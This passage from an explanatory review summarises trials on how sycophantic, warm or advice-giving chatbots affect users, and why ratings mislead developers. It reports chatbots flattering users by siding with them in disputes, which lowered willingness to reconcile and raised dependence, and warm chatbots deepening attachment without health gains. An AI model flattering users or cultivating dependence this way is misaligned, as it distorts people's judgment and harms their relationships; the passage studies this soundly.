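Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do, while the other disapproved.

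Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the difference that agreeable replies made, in points.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
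| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the agreeable chatbot more. A developer who trained on any of these opinions would have rewarded the version that left people less willing to reconcile. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that could distort their judgment. This trial assigned participants at random, so it shows that the agreement itself raised the ratings.

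In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought a person had written it rated it more highly, but agreement swayed both groups by about the same amount. A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to participants' judgments, so making a chatbot sound more neutral would probably not solve the problem.

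Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and did not check whether anyone later apologised. Their closest measure of behaviour was a message participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. In it, 75% of those who read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an agreeable one. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise.

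In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) reported a longer trial that also tested a neutral version. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the US to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the agreeable version found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice.

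However, people with the agreeable version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the agreeable group about 56% of the time. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people.

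Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and three of the trial's four main measures showed no significant difference between the two groups: how well participants felt other people understood them, their intellectual humility and how favourably they rated themselves. The fourth compared how inclined participants were to seek advice from friends and family with how inclined they were to seek it from the chatbot, and the agreeable version narrowed that gap by 0.37 points out of 7. The trial is therefore better evidence that agreement brought no wider benefit than that it did much harm. The researchers also chose topics on which agreement could be harmful, so the effects in everyday use may be smaller.

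In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Another 391 people rated the agreeable version higher than the neutral one for emotional support but not for information. People can apparently tell emotional support from information when asked about each separately, but a thumbs-up or a side-by-side choice combines the two.

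### A month with a warmer chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested warmth instead of agreement. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, sharing feelings or claiming to have had experiences. They made the chatbot warmer by adding this pattern and colder by subtracting it. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of the chatbot and had them talk to it for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

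People rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100. The difference in rated helpfulness was only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Developers usually collect preferences about single conversations, so they would measure the appeal of warmth when it is strongest.

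People who used warm versions also became more attached. They scored 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended and 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

None of this improved people's health. The team combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Compared with the cold versions, the warm versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow, so any benefit was small. The result doesn't show whether talking to a chatbot helps at all, because everyone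 in the trial had one.

The team also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal, emotional topics or political ones. People initially found the emotional conversations more likeable and engaging, but ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. Over the month, they rated these conversations 4.3 points less helpful than the political ones. In both of the trial's main comparisons, helpfulness ratings predicted the health results better than likeability ratings. But developers can't rely on simply asking whether a chatbot is "helpful", because Ibrahim and colleagues' participants rated the agreeable chatbot more helpful without gaining any measured benefit.

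### Heavy use and loneliness

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran another month-long trial, reported in Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

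People spent the most time with the expressive voice, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. For a given amount of daily use, they were also slightly less lonely and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. If the coefficient for loneliness (−0.03) is in points on the study's scale of 1 to 4, the effect is about 0.04 standard deviations. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

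Even these comparisons are not purely randomised, because they adjust for time spent, which the voice affected. Six minutes a day is typical for users of the expressive voice but unusually long for text users, so the adjustment compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users. If longer use increases loneliness, the adjustment also leaves out part of the voice's effect on loneliness.

The trial's other main result was that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people, were more dependent on the chatbot and had more signs of compulsive use. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. The team adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT more as a result. Time spent is a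 poor measure of success whether heavy use causes loneliness or results from it.

People's opinions of the chatbot also had mixed associations with how they fared. Those who trusted it more were more dependent on it, while those who thought it cared about their feelings socialised slightly more with other people. These are also correlations. Because every participant used a chatbot, we can't tell from the trial why average loneliness fell slightly over the month. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

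### Advice that people follow

Acting on advice takes more commitment than clicking a button. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested whether it is also a better sign that the advice was useful, using 2,302 participants in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly assigned control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

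Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. They followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. But their well-being, measured by a score that combined several questionnaires, was no better than the control group's (difference −0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Immediately after the conversation, they had felt slightly worse than the control group (−0.09).

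At the follow-up, people's opinions of the advice agreed with the measurements. When asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better, the two groups gave similar answers. People whose chatbot had access to their personal details had slightly higher well-being at follow-up than those whose chatbot did not (+0.05), and those who followed the personalised advice also reported slightly more benefit from it. Asking people after they have had time to use the advice may therefore be more accurate than asking at the end of the chat, though the trial did not directly compare the two.

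Opinion and outcome might also agree because the same people reported both. People who had followed advice reported higher well-being and more benefit, whether the conversation was about a problem or a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues point out that motivated people might follow more advice and also feel better for other reasons.

The trial also does not show that the advice was worthless. The control group received some advice too, and measuring well-being after three weeks could miss the benefit of career advice that might lead to a better job in six months.

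*Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025) reports another case in which people's ratings were a reasonable guide to which chatbot's advice they would follow. HealthGuru, a chatbot for people who want to sleep better, adapts its suggestions to details such as the weather and nearby parks. Participants rated its advice more relevant than a baseline chatbot's (a median of 3.81 against 3.34) and followed more of it (48% against 37%). But going for a suggested jog is only a step towards sleeping better, and in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people followed more advice without any gain in well-being over the control group.

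Advice can impress people without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants make a donation decision with real money after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the groups, so a high rating for being convincing was no sign that a chatbot had changed anyone's decision. The study doesn't show whether the advice was good, because the decision had no right answer.

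### Programmers who felt faster

Researchers can measure whether AI helps people at work more directly by timing their tasks. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced programmers working on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

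Afterwards, the programmers still believed AI had made them faster. METR puts the average overestimate at about 40 percentage points. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the programmers' estimates implied about 80.

This result is now useful mainly as evidence about perception, because AI tools have changed so much since early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The table includes the results published in February (METR, 2026).

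| Experiment | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, though neither interval rules out a slowdown. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One reported avoiding any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI might have saved the most time.

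Programmers who now say AI speeds them up are probably right, but the size of the gain is uncertain. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. That means taking 67% less time, a far larger saving than either estimate from late 2025, though the survey covered different people and somewhat newer tools. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times. They may have been using AI for extra tasks that were quick but not very important.

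METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected. METR knows of only one study, its own from 2025, that has measured both belief and results for the same people on the same scale. So there is no good estimate of how far programmers misjudge today's tools.

### Why developers rarely see the outcome

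Outcomes arrive much later than ratings. Luettgau and colleagues waited two to three weeks to measure them, and Kirk and colleagues waited four weeks. Cursor, by contrast, can use programmers' reactions to update its model within five hours. A developer that waits for outcomes may learn about a model it has already replaced. Luettgau and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and published their results in November 2025, three months before OpenAI was due to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

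A chatbot's effect on an outcome such as a person's mood over a month is also hard to detect, because mood depends on work, health and family. A rule of thumb for A/B tests is that detecting a difference of d standard deviations takes about 16/d² people per group. Detecting the difference of 0.20 that Ibrahim and colleagues found in social satisfaction takes about 400 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,400. Asking everyone the same questions before the trial reduces these numbers. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, detecting the smaller difference takes about 2,300 people per group instead of 6,400.

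Even with a reliable result, a developer would have to work out which answers produced it. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 300 each, but each person had only one final loneliness score. Like return visits, such a score is little use for reinforcement learning. Simulating the consequences of each conversation, as Liang and colleagues did for shoppers, avoids this problem but introduces its own errors.

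Developers also can't see most outcomes. If a user closes the chat and apologises to a sister, the logs don't record it. About 95% of Luettgau and colleagues' participants returned for the follow-up, but they had signed up for a study. Ordinary users have much less reason to answer questions weeks later.

Even a user who reports back may not know whether the chatbot helped, because that depends on what would have happened without it. The programmers in METR's study did some tasks with AI and others without, but misjudged whether AI had saved them time. Researchers can measure whether a chatbot helps by using a control group, but this becomes harder as people grow unwilling to give up the tool. A developer can avoid that problem by comparing two versions of its chatbot, but will learn only which version is better, not whether either leaves people better off than having no chatbot.
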